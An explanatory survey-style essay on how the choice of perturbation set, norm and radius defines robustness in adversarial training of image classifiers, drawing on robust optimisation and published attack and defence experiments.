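# The perturbation set in adversarial training: how the choice of allowed changes defines robustness

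## Robust optimisation and adversarial training: the background

Adversarial training is a machine learning method that makes a model harder to fool. Ordinary training fits a model to unaltered examples. In adversarial training, an algorithm first alters each example to make the model's error as large as possible, within limits the developer chooses, and then fits the model to the altered version. Those limits define the perturbation set, written S, which contains every change the developer wants the model to withstand. Most of the early work dealt with image classifiers, where a change is a shift in the brightness of some pixels, but the method applies to any input stored as numbers, such as a heart trace or a table of blood results. Both the mathematics and the problem of how to choose the set come from robust optimisation, the study of how to make decisions that still work well when the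 data behind them are partly wrong.

### Average loss and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input x, such as the list of an image's pixel values, and returns a label. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, the parameters, written θ. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier's answer for x fits the correct label y. The loss is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Ordinary training searches for the θ with the smallest average loss over the training examples, in the hope that the average over future inputs will be small too. But the average can be small even when the loss on some inputs is enormous, as long as those inputs almost never occur in the data.

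An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong even though it differs from a correctly classified input by a change that a person would barely notice. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, trace the discovery of such examples to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who searched for small changes that would make a model misclassify an image.

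Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave part of the explanation in 2014, which is that tiny changes add up when an input has many entries. For example, suppose a model multiplies each of the 784 pixel values in a 28-by-28 image by a weight of +1 or −1 and sums the results. If every pixel value changes by 0.01, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum rises by 7.84, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

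### Decisions that must hold for a whole set

Solutions to optimisation problems can be fragile in a similar way, even without an attacker. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) open *Robust Optimization* with PILOT4, a linear programme (a linear cost to minimise under linear constraints) from a public test library, with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Many of its coefficients are figures like −15.79081, which probably describe machines or forecasts of demand and which nobody can know to seven digits. Ben-Tal and colleagues assumed that such coefficients were accurate to within 0.1% and tested one constraint at the solution that standard software reports as optimal. The worst combination of errors violated the constraint by as much as 450% of its right-hand side. With random errors of the same size, the solution violated the constraint half the time, and the average violation was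 125%.

Robust optimisation replaces the single best guess at the data with an uncertainty set U, which holds every value that the data might take. A decision d then has to satisfy the constraints for all of U, and the field judges it by its cost under the worst u:

$$\min_{d}\;\max_{u\in U}\;\mathrm{cost}(d,u)$$

The worst-case rule is older than adversarial training. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose 1945 paper on decision rules includes the minimax principle, minimising the maximum risk, in its title. A. L. Soyster applied the idea to linear programming in 1973, but Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two further publications in the next twenty years. Around 1997 several groups took it up again, including El Ghaoui's and that of Ben-Tal and Nemirovski. In *Theory and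 applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) attribute the rapid growth that followed partly to faster computers and better algorithms for convex problems.

The protection covers only data inside the uncertainty set U. Ben-Tal and colleagues explicitly assume that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences when, and only when, the data fall inside U. In their example, a design may guarantee survival for deviations below 15% and still prove fatal at 15.1%. Someone worried about the 15.1% case can enlarge the set to 30%, much as a civil engineer calculates the thickness of a bar and then multiplies it by 1.2 or 1.5.

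However, each value added to U places a further condition on the decision. The best achievable worst-case result can therefore only stay the same or get worse, and the decision tends to move away from the one that does best on typical data. According to *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim named this trade-off the "price of robustness". They also proposed managing it with a budget of uncertainty, which *Effective Budget of Uncertainty for Classes of Robust Optimization* (2019) describes. A budget of zero means that the data are exactly as stated, and a larger budget allows larger departures. The 2021 paper reverses the procedure, so that the user first fixes the price of robustness and then looks for the most robust solution within that limit.

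The loss in objective value from robustness varies greatly. Protecting against errors of 0.1% worsens the objective value by less than 1% for every problem in the library that includes PILOT4. But *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) warns that a very large uncertainty set can produce decisions too cautious to use.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size, and ranking shapes requires some idea of which errors to expect. Bertsimas and colleagues show this with an investor who divides money among ten risky assets and cash. Using 300 months of past returns, they compared three shapes of uncertainty set, each at 200 sizes, with an exact method that treats the past returns as the true probabilities. Bigger sets generally meant a lower expected return and a smaller chance of losing money. When the future matched the past, the exact method did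 best, though only by a small margin over two of the shapes. The third shape, which limits the total deviation summed over all the assets, seemed too cautious. They then altered each return at random by up to 2%. At least one of the robust portfolios now always beat the exact method's, and the third shape's results hardly changed.

Ben-Tal and colleagues call specifying the uncertainty set U "mainly a modeling issue", one to settle from the application. They make an exception for cases where somebody already has a probability model of the errors, which can be translated mathematically into a set. In practice, the choice also depends on computation, which has little to do with the application. Many uncertainty sets lead to problems that no known algorithm solves in reasonable time, while boxes, ellipsoids and other regular shapes often lead to problems that software handles easily. This is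 a good reason to use a regular shape, but it isn't evidence that real errors have that shape.

### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training the form in which most people now know it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The symbol δ stands for a change, a list of numbers as long as x, and x + δ is the altered input. The maximum over δ in S is the largest loss that a permitted change can cause. The symbol 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over D, the distribution that produces the inputs and their labels. The minimum over θ means choosing the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

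The formula nests one problem inside another. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the change in S that most increases a fixed model's loss. The outer minimisation is the developer's problem of training the model to keep that worst-case loss low. An algorithm alternates between them, altering a batch of examples and then adjusting θ to fit the altered batch. Finding the exact inner maximum is generally infeasible for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to S after each step.

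Every useful choice of S lies between two extremes. If S contains only the zero change, the inner maximum is the loss on the original input, and adversarial training reduces to ordinary training. If S contains every possible change, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so no model can do better than one that gives every image the same answer.

The formula uses the same label y for x and for every x + δ, so S must contain only changes that preserve the correct label. If S contains a change that turns a 3 into an 8, adversarial training will teach the model to classify that 8 as a 3.

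Earlier defences often aimed at particular known attacks. If the worst loss over S is small, however, the loss is small for every change in S, whichever attack finds it, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. This guarantee does not extend to changes outside S, as with the 15.1% deviation. Security researchers use the term threat model for a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, point of access and permitted changes, and S formalises only the permitted changes.

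Adversarial training also trades some ordinary performance for robustness. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues report 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robust methods across statistics, optimisation and machine learning, still lists poorer performance under normal conditions and extra computation among the drawbacks of robustness.

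### Measuring the size of a change

Most work on adversarial training defines S through a norm, a rule that assigns a single size to a list of numbers. The table applies the four commonly used norms to a change in four pixel values, δ = (3, 0, −4, 0).

| Norm | Definition | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of entries other than zero | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute values | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of the squares (ordinary distance) | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
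| ℓ∞ | largest absolute value | 4 |

ℓ0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change leaves the count unchanged, but it is still called one. A norm ball is the set of all changes whose size is at most a fixed threshold, the radius, written ε. With a radius of 5, the change in the table is inside the ℓ∞ ball and exactly on the boundary of the ℓ2 ball, so both allow it, but it is outside the ℓ1 ball.

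### The reading of 2015

Two years before Mądry and colleagues, Shaham and colleagues had already read adversarial training as robust optimisation. They gave each training example xᵢ an uncertainty set Uᵢ of its own and wrote

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{\tilde{x}_i\in U_i} J(\theta,\tilde{x}_i,y_i)$$

where J is the loss and x̃ᵢ the altered example. Apart from notation, this is the later formula with a sum over m training examples in place of the average over D. Goodfellow and colleagues had been training on examples in which every pixel moved by ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that pixel). Shaham and colleagues showed that this recipe is a one-step approximation to the inner maximum when Uᵢ is an ℓ∞ ball. With an ℓ1 ball the same single step puts the whole change into one pixel, and they found handwritten digits that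 a network misread after just such a change.

Their own algorithm takes one step for the attacker and one for the model, which they expected to double the training time. To test it, they collected 1,203 altered images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, all of which an ordinary network misclassified. The network classified 33.83% of them correctly after retraining with ℓ1 balls, 76.55% with ℓ2 balls and 79.96% with ℓ∞ balls. Accuracy on unaltered digits rose slightly, from 99.09% to as much as 99.33%.

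The evidence is weaker than it looks. The 1,203 digits came from attacks on the old network, so they are a poor test of what an attacker could do to the new ones. Shaham and colleagues later attacked the retrained networks directly, but with a single gradient step, and Mądry and colleagues consider such tests unreliable. They point to a reported accuracy of 70% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.7, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, from which no classifier can read a digit. The formula is as valid with a radius of 0.7 as with 0.1, so it does not reveal this problem.

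### What the formula leaves to its user

The perturbation set S is an input to the min-max problem, like the training data. Two developers with the same data and network can choose different sets, solve their problems equally well and end up with different models, each robust under its own choice of S. This suggests a thesis to test against the later research: the formula defines robustness only once someone has chosen S, and it does not determine that choice.

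In the founding papers, Shaham and colleagues leave the perturbation sets to be chosen to suit the problem. Mądry and colleagues want their set S, for images, to capture what looks alike to a person, and they adopt the ℓ∞ ball as a natural notion that others had already studied. They add that "more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity are an important direction for future research". Perceptual similarity only makes sense as a standard for inputs that people judge by eye, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a column of laboratory values.

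The thesis would matter little if every sensible set led to much the same model. The spread from 34% to 80% in the MNIST experiment is early but weak evidence that the norm can matter, given how the test digits were produced. The thesis would also be much weaker if data could settle the choice. *Which Directions Matter?* (Chumpitaz-Flores, Duong and colleagues, 2026) partly achieves this by treating the uncertainty set as something to design. Its method starts from a finite list of candidate directions of change and keeps the few that matter most. It then sets the radius from observed perturbations so that, with high confidence, no more than a chosen share of future ones will exceed it along the directions kept. The theory covers objectives that vary linearly with the perturbation, which the loss of a neural network generally does not. Someone also still has to draw up the list, choose the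 acceptable share and collect the observations. The calibration assumes that future perturbations come from the same source as the observed ones, which is reasonable for the drift of a measuring instrument but much less so for an attacker, who can see where the boundary lies and choose a perturbation beyond it.

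## Choosing the norm: what counts as a small change

The norm determines the shape of a norm ball, and the radius its size. The shape matters because an attacker can spread a limited amount of change across many input values or concentrate it in a few, and each norm limits these two strategies differently.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total, which run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps at the same time. An ℓ0 ball with a limit of ten pixels lets the attacker change ten pixels to any colour but none of the other 1,014. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms let the attacker trade the number of values changed against the size of each change. With a radius of 1, both allow a single value to move across its whole range. If the attacker changes 100 values equally, the ℓ1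 ball allows 0.01 for each and the ℓ2 ball allows 0.1, because squaring shrinks numbers below 1. At the same radius, the ℓ2 ball therefore allows much larger changes than the ℓ1 ball when they are spread over many values.

Researchers have defended particular norms on different grounds. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases the ℓ∞ norm on the precision of the sensor. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes, however many pixels they affect. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) starts from the changes an attacker would prefer to make. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, which suggests ℓ1. Someone altering an image may prefer a slight blur over the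 whole picture to a few conspicuous dots, which suggests ℓ2. Both arguments depend on facts about the application and may not hold for another kind of input.

### The worst change to a linear classifier

The effect of the norm is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, where w contains a weight for each input value and b is a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Suppose the correct class is the positive one. Adding a change δ to the input makes the score w·x + b + w·δ. The attacker controls only the last term and wants it as low as possible.

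Every change in a ball of radius ε is ε times some change u in the ball of radius 1. The ball is also symmetric, so if it contains u it contains −u. The lowest score the attacker can reach is therefore

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; w\cdot(x+\delta)+b \;=\; w\cdot x+b-\varepsilon\|w\|_*,\qquad \|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u$$

The quantity ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, the largest effect that a change of size 1 can have on the score. It has a simple formula for each of the usual norms.

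| Norm that limits the change | Attacker's best move | Drop in the score |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | move every entry by ε, against the sign of its weight | ε × sum of the absolute weights (ℓ1 norm of w) |
| ℓ2 | move each entry in proportion to its weight | ε × ordinary length of w (ℓ2 norm of w) |
| ℓ1 | put the whole change into the entry with the largest weight | ε × largest absolute weight (ℓ∞ norm of w) |

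ℓ0 has no row in the table because it does not limit how far an entry may move. Only the range of valid values does that, and the attacker picks the entries where the weight times the available room is largest.

### Two classifiers that change places

Dividing the score by the dual norm of the weights gives the distance to the decision boundary, which is the smallest radius at which an attacker can bring the score to zero. For example, suppose classifier A has weights (5, 0), classifier B has weights (3, 4), and both have b = 0. Both give the input x = (2, 1) a score of 10.

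| Norm | Distance for A | Distance for B | More robust at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 10/5 = 2 | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | A |
| ℓ2 | 10/5 = 2 | 10/5 = 2 | equal |
| ℓ1 | 10/5 = 2 | 10/4 = 2.5 | B |

Classifier A ignores the second entry, so the attacker has to lower the first from 2 to 0 whatever the norm. Classifier B uses both entries. Under ℓ∞ the attacker can lower both by 1.43 and reach (0.57, −0.43), where the two contributions cancel. Under ℓ1 the two reductions would add up, so the attacker makes a smaller total change by lowering only the second entry, from 1 to −1.5.

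At this input, only A is robust with an ℓ∞ radius of 1.8, and only B is robust with an ℓ1 radius of 2.2. The input, weights and scores are the same in both cases, so they alone don't determine which classifier is robust.

The same pattern appears in higher dimensions. According to *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018), linear classifiers with sparse weights (mostly zeros, like A's) tend to resist ℓ∞ attacks better, while a classifier with dense weights can be nearly optimal against ℓ2 attacks under some assumptions about the data.

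### From a norm to a regulariser

The dual norm also shows what adversarial training does to a linear model. Logistic regression, a standard linear method, has the loss ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where y is +1 or −1 and ζ(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). Substituting the worst score for the ordinary one gives

$$\min_{w,b}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_*-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\big]$$

The change δ no longer appears in the problem, which now has a penalty on the size of the weights instead. Statisticians call such a penalty a regulariser, and used it to stop models from fitting noise long before adversarial training. Here, the choice of S determines the regulariser. An ℓ∞ set penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which favours sparse weights, while an ℓ1 set penalises the largest weight, which favours many weights of similar size.

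Goodfellow and colleagues derived the ℓ∞ version and contrasted it with the usual ℓ1 penalty. The usual penalty is added to the loss, so it keeps pushing the weights down throughout training. The adversarial penalty sits inside ζ, which is almost flat once the model classifies an example with a wide margin, so the penalty fades for that example. In their experiments, adversarial training with a radius of 0.25 worked well for a neural network on handwritten digits, but an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the network's first layer kept the training error above 5% even with a coefficient of only 0.0025.

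For support vector machines, another family of linear classifiers, the match with an ordinary penalty is exact, as Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) showed in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*. The robust problem behind it uses a different kind of set, however. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) writes it out as one budget λ that the adversary divides among all the training examples:

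$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_m\|\delta_m\|_*\le\lambda}\;\sum_m\big[1-y_m(w\cdot(x_m-\delta_m)-b)\big]_+\;=\;\min_{w,b}\;\lambda\|w\|+\sum_m\big[1-y_m(w\cdot x_m-b)\big]_+$$

The bracket [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. If no linear boundary separates the classes, at least one example always has a positive loss. The adversary can use the entire budget on that example and raise the total loss by exactly λ‖w‖. Adversarial training usually gives each input its own ball, so the penalty stays inside each example's loss.

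Regression has similar equivalences. Shaham and colleagues note that the lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights, protects against errors with a separate ℓ2 limit on each column of the data table, and that this robustness makes some of its weights zero. Ridge regression, which penalises the ℓ2 norm, protects against errors with one limit on the whole table. But *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) finds that such equivalences hold only under certain conditions on the uncertainty set, so not every S corresponds to a familiar regulariser.

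*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) tested the correspondence on synthetic data that a linear boundary can separate, with more input values than examples. It measured the largest radius each trained model withstood without error. An ℓ1 penalty gave the largest ℓ∞ radius, an ℓ2 penalty the largest ℓ2 radius and an ℓ∞ penalty the largest ℓ1 radius. The gaps between the methods widened as the number of input values per example grew.

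Faghri and colleagues also proved that the choice of optimiser favours a particular perturbation set even when the developer specifies none. Among the many linear models that fit linearly separable data perfectly, plain gradient descent tends towards the one that is most robust in ℓ2. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, tends towards the most robust in ℓ∞, and sign gradient descent, which moves all weights by equal steps, tends towards the most robust in ℓ1. This explains a result in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation* (Salehi and Hassibi, 2020). If every training point has an ℓ2 ball of the same radius, and the radius is smaller than the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, adversarial training by gradient descent reaches the same boundary as ordinary training and only rescales the weights. So for linear models on separable data,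 the choice of norm can change the classifier even when the choice of radius does not.

Demontis and colleagues tested for the effect in real data. They trained support vector machines with different penalties to detect spam, using the presence or absence of 200 terms, and malicious PDF files, using counts of 114 keywords. A simulated attacker with full knowledge of the classifier then changed more and more of these features. The attacker could only add keywords to the PDF files, since removing them might break the file. The classifier with the ℓ∞ penalty, the theoretically prescribed choice against an ℓ1 attacker, lost performance most slowly in both tasks. The experiment was small, with 1,000 emails or files split equally between training and testing. The criterion for tuning the classifiers also directly rewarded even weights, so the penalty may not fully explain the result.

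Close to a given input, a neural network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Penalizing the ℓ1 norm of that gradient should therefore help against ℓ∞ attacks. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ1 penalty generally resisted small ℓ∞ attacks better than those trained with an ℓ2 penalty. This is weak evidence, because the attack took only a single gradient step.

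### Converting between norms

It would be convenient if a guarantee in one norm could be translated into another by adjusting the radius. For an input with n values, the sizes of a change δ satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3072 values, so the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation can be anywhere from 1 to √3072 ≈ 55.4 times its ℓ∞ norm. At a corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, every value has changed by 8/255. That corner is 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74 from the original image in ℓ2 distance and 3072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.4 in ℓ1 distance.

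An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 therefore covers the whole ℓ∞ ball. But it also covers turning one black pixel white, a change with an ℓ2 size of √3 ≈ 1.73 that moves three values by 255 steps each, where the ℓ∞ ball allows at most 8. The largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the ℓ∞ ball has a radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03. An ℓ2 ball with a radius between 0.03 and 1.74 leaves out some changes in the ℓ∞ ball and includes others that are not in it. We can therefore infer little about accuracy on one ball from accuracy on the other unless one contains the other. The gap between the two radii widens with image size. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 12.2 to cover the same ℓ∞ ball.

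### Threshold attacks and few-pixel attacks

Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, argue that a fair test of a classifier needs both extremes, ℓ∞ and ℓ0. They define an attack as the search for the change that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct class while keeping the norm of the change at or below a threshold th. Both of their attacks are black-box, using only the model's outputs and not its gradients.

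The threshold attack limits the ℓ∞ norm. It searches over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and can change each by up to th steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The few-pixel attack limits the ℓ0 norm, so it can recolour up to th pixels. For each pixel, it searches over five numbers, two for position and three for colour. It extends the earlier one-pixel attack, in which Vargas and other colleagues changed a classifier's output by altering a single pixel.

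Kotyan and Vargas run both attacks at th = 1, 3, 5 and 10, which they call robustness levels. A classifier that no threshold attack at level 1 can fool would be "1-threshold-safe", and one that no single-pixel change can fool would be "1-pixel-safe". Researchers can use these levels to compare classifiers at an equal radius, but the two attacks aren't equivalent at the same level, since th = 10 means ten brightness steps in the threshold attack and ten pixels in the pixel attack.

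They first compare ResNet, a widely used design for image networks, with CapsNet, which arranges its neurons in small groups called capsules. They attacked 100 random CIFAR-10 images with two search methods, differential evolution (DE) and the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). Both methods generate many candidate changes and refine the better ones. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better for the classifier.

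| Search | th | Few-pixel (ℓ0) on ResNet | Few-pixel (ℓ0) on CapsNet | Threshold (ℓ∞) on ResNet | Threshold (ℓ∞) on CapsNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 1 | 12% | 20% | 33% | 13% |
| CMA-ES | 3 | 52% | 39% | 71% | 34% |
| CMA-ES | 5 | 73% | 40% | 76% | 72% |
| CMA-ES | 10 | 85% | 41% | 83% | 97% |
| DE | 1 | 24% | 21% | 5% | 11% |
| DE | 3 | 70% | 37% | 23% | 13% |
| DE | 5 | 75% | 49% | 53% | 15% |
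| DE | 10 | 79% | 57% | 82% | 23% |

Changing the norm reverses the robustness ranking of two real networks, ResNet and CapsNet, as it did for classifiers A and B. At th = 10 with the CMA-ES search, few-pixel attacks succeed on 85% of images for ResNet and 41% for CapsNet, so CapsNet looks far more robust. It looks less robust under threshold attacks, which succeed on 83% of images for ResNet and 97% for CapsNet.

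The robustness ranking also depends on the radius and the search method. Under threshold attacks at th = 1 and th = 3, CapsNet is clearly the more robust. At th = 10, threshold attacks using DE instead of CMA-ES succeed on only 23% of images for CapsNet, which would make it look highly robust. The 97% success rate with CMA-ES shows that successful changes existed for many more images and DE missed them.

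The journal version, also titled *Adversarial robustness assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2022), has the same 32 figures. In both versions, the text gives 52% for DE against CapsNet where the table has 57%, and a larger table of CMA-ES results repeats CapsNet's DE figures for the few-pixel attack. Neither error affects the main result, since 57% is well below 85%. A further run on different images gave the same order, with 90% for ResNet and 63% for CapsNet under few-pixel attacks, and 83% for ResNet and 97% for CapsNet under threshold attacks. With about 100 images per run, chance could explain differences of a few points, but these are larger.

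The larger table covers seven network designs and three defences, and none of them was completely safe even at level 1. One defence was a ResNet adversarially trained with PGD inside an ℓ∞ ball. At th = 10, threshold attacks succeeded on 57% of its images, compared with 83% for the ordinary ResNet, while few-pixel attacks succeeded on 86%, compared with 85%. Training against an ℓ∞ set gave some protection against ℓ∞ changes but no detectable protection in this test against ℓ0 changes. Training against several norms at once is a possible remedy, but it has its own drawbacks.

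Two types of attack can also have similar success rates but succeed on different images. For the ordinary ResNet at th = 10, the two success rates differed by only two points, yet about 17% of the images were vulnerable to one type of attack and not the other.

### Do ℓ1 and ℓ2 admit unrecognisable images?

Kotyan and Vargas leave out ℓ1 and ℓ2, arguing that these norms limit the total change but not where it goes. As a counter-example, they show an image that people can no longer recognise after a change with an ℓ2 size of only 356, with pixel values from 0 to 255. They give 765 as the largest ℓ2 size of a one-pixel change, but that is the largest ℓ1 size, 3 × 255. The largest ℓ2 size is 255 × √3, or about 442. The counter-example still holds because 356 is also below 442.

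A smaller radius would answer this objection. By the inequality above, every change inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 10 is also inside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 10. If threshold attacks at th = 10 can't make an image unrecognisable, then ℓ2 attacks with that radius can't either, and the same holds for ℓ1. ℓ∞ and ℓ0 also admit unrecognisable images once th is large enough, and Kotyan and Vargas themselves rely on low values of th. A safe change also need not have a small ℓ2 size. The corner of their own threshold ball at th = 10 has an ℓ2 size of 554, well above the 356 of the ruined image.

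So the counter-example shows that one ℓ2 ball cannot replace both of their tests, though it does not rule out ℓ2 as a norm. A ball that includes every one-pixel change needs a radius of 442, and a ball that large also contains the ruined image. Anyone who worries about both isolated large changes and faint widespread ones therefore has a reason to test for them separately.

The case against ℓ1 is weaker. An ℓ1 budget of 765 can turn one black pixel white, move 30 values by about 25 steps each, or move all 3,072 values by a quarter of a step. None of these changes would hide the content of an ordinary photograph. Kotyan and Vargas report only the ℓ2 size of their counter-example.

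Even a small ℓ1 budget can make a demanding test. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) used a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so this was enough to move only four of an image's 3,072 values across their whole range. One attack changed a standard ResNet's answer on 96% of the images it had classified correctly. They then capped the change to any single value, which turns the set into the overlap of an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball. In all 18 combinations of attack, ordinarily trained network and data set, a cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success, with a median of 97%. The attacks spread the same budget over more values. A developer who objects to the concentrated changes that ℓ1 allows can therefore forbid most of them and still have a severe test of an ordinary network.

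Results for adversarially trained networks were mixed. For an ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ changes, the stronger of two ℓ1 attacks succeeded on 21% of images, and every cap that Shirian and colleagues tried reduced its successes by more than a twentieth. The weaker attack succeeded on only 6% of images, but a cap of 4/255 did not reduce its successes. The stronger attack's result fits the pattern in the adversarially trained ResNet, which had gained protection against small changes to every pixel but remained vulnerable to large changes in a few.

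Human perception does not single out one norm either. Faghri and colleagues cite two studies which argue that none of ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perfectly matches human judgements of similarity. They conclude that for any such norm and any radius, some permitted change will alter what a person sees. When the radius is very small, this can only be true of images that people already find ambiguous, but at the radii in common use it is a practical concern. It applies equally to the two norms that Kotyan and Vargas keep and the two they reject.

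## Choosing the radius: how large a change to allow

Once a developer has chosen a norm, the radius ε determines how far the perturbation set S extends. Every change in the set must preserve the correct label, which puts an upper limit on ε. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that small changes don't alter the true class. If a change in S does alter it, both training and testing treat a right answer as an error.

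Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put this limit into symbols. They write O(x) for the label that people would give to x, and ⊥ for the answer "none of the classes". The smallest change that moves x from its class y into another class has the size

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}$$

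A radius is small enough at x if ε < ε\*(x). A stricter condition would also exclude changes that lead to ⊥, since nobody can expect a model to recognize a 3 where people see no digit. The limit varies between inputs. A sloppy 4 may need only a short extra stroke to become a 9, so a single radius for a whole data set must be less than the smallest ε\*(x) in it. Computing ε\*(x) would require people to label every altered image near x, which is impossible. Distances between labeled examples are much easier to obtain.

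### The separation rule

Suppose that any two inputs of different classes lie at least r apart in the chosen norm, and that 2ε < r. Take an input x and let an attacker move it by at most ε, to a point z. For every input x′ of another class, the triangle inequality gives

$$\mathrm{dist}(z,x')\;\ge\;\mathrm{dist}(x,x')-\mathrm{dist}(x,z)\;\ge\; r-\varepsilon\;>\;\varepsilon$$

The point z is therefore within ε of its own class and more than ε from all others. A classifier that assigns every point to the class with the nearest member correctly classifies x and every point in the ball around it. The same holds for every other input, so this classifier is perfectly accurate and robust.

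Conversely, if two inputs with different labels are no more than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them lies in both balls. A classifier can give that point only one label, so it can't be robust and correct at both inputs.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, proved the first half of the rule, using r for half the gap between classes instead of the whole gap. They also showed that the classifier can use scores that change gradually as the input moves, a property called local Lipschitzness. To check whether real data satisfy the rule, they measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest training images with different labels in each of four image collections. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table compares the measured distances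 with the radii researchers usually choose.

| Data set | Smallest distance between classes | Upper limit on ε (half the distance) | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

All the usual radii are below the limit, although the one for MNIST is close to it. Some researchers have also used a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, at which the balls around at least two training digits with different labels overlap.

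A minimum depends on a single pair of images, so one mislabeled or noisy image can distort it. Yang and colleagues reached the SVHN figure only after removing three of 73,257 images, two of them copies of the same image with different labels and the third mostly noise. They found a few similar cases in Restricted ImageNet. Adding images or classes can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the limit for the whole of ImageNet may be lower than the one for the subset.

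The usual radii predate these measurements. Mądry and colleagues trained their networks at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in 2017, and later researchers kept both numbers because robust accuracies are comparable only at the same radius. The choice has varied more on ImageNet, where 4/255 is now usual but Yang and colleagues took 0.005, or about 1.3/255, as typical in 2020. Researchers have also adopted these numbers for other kinds of images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 for its main experiments and repeats some of them at 8/255 because that radius is common on CIFAR-10.

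For any collection of images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the separation rule 2ε < r also requires ε to be below 0.5, because two images are at most 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. At a radius of 0.5 or more, the ball around every image contains the uniform grey image. A classifier assigns that grey image to only one class, so it can be robustly correct only on inputs of that class. With ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy is at most 10%, far below the 70% once reported at a radius of 0.7.

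### Changes that alter the true label

The separation rule covers only images in the data set, but a ball also contains countless images that nobody has collected. People may assign some of these to a different class than the original image. If the model keeps its original answer on such an image, Tramèr and colleagues call the image an invariance adversarial example. This mistake is the opposite of the familiar one, because the model fails to react to a change that matters.

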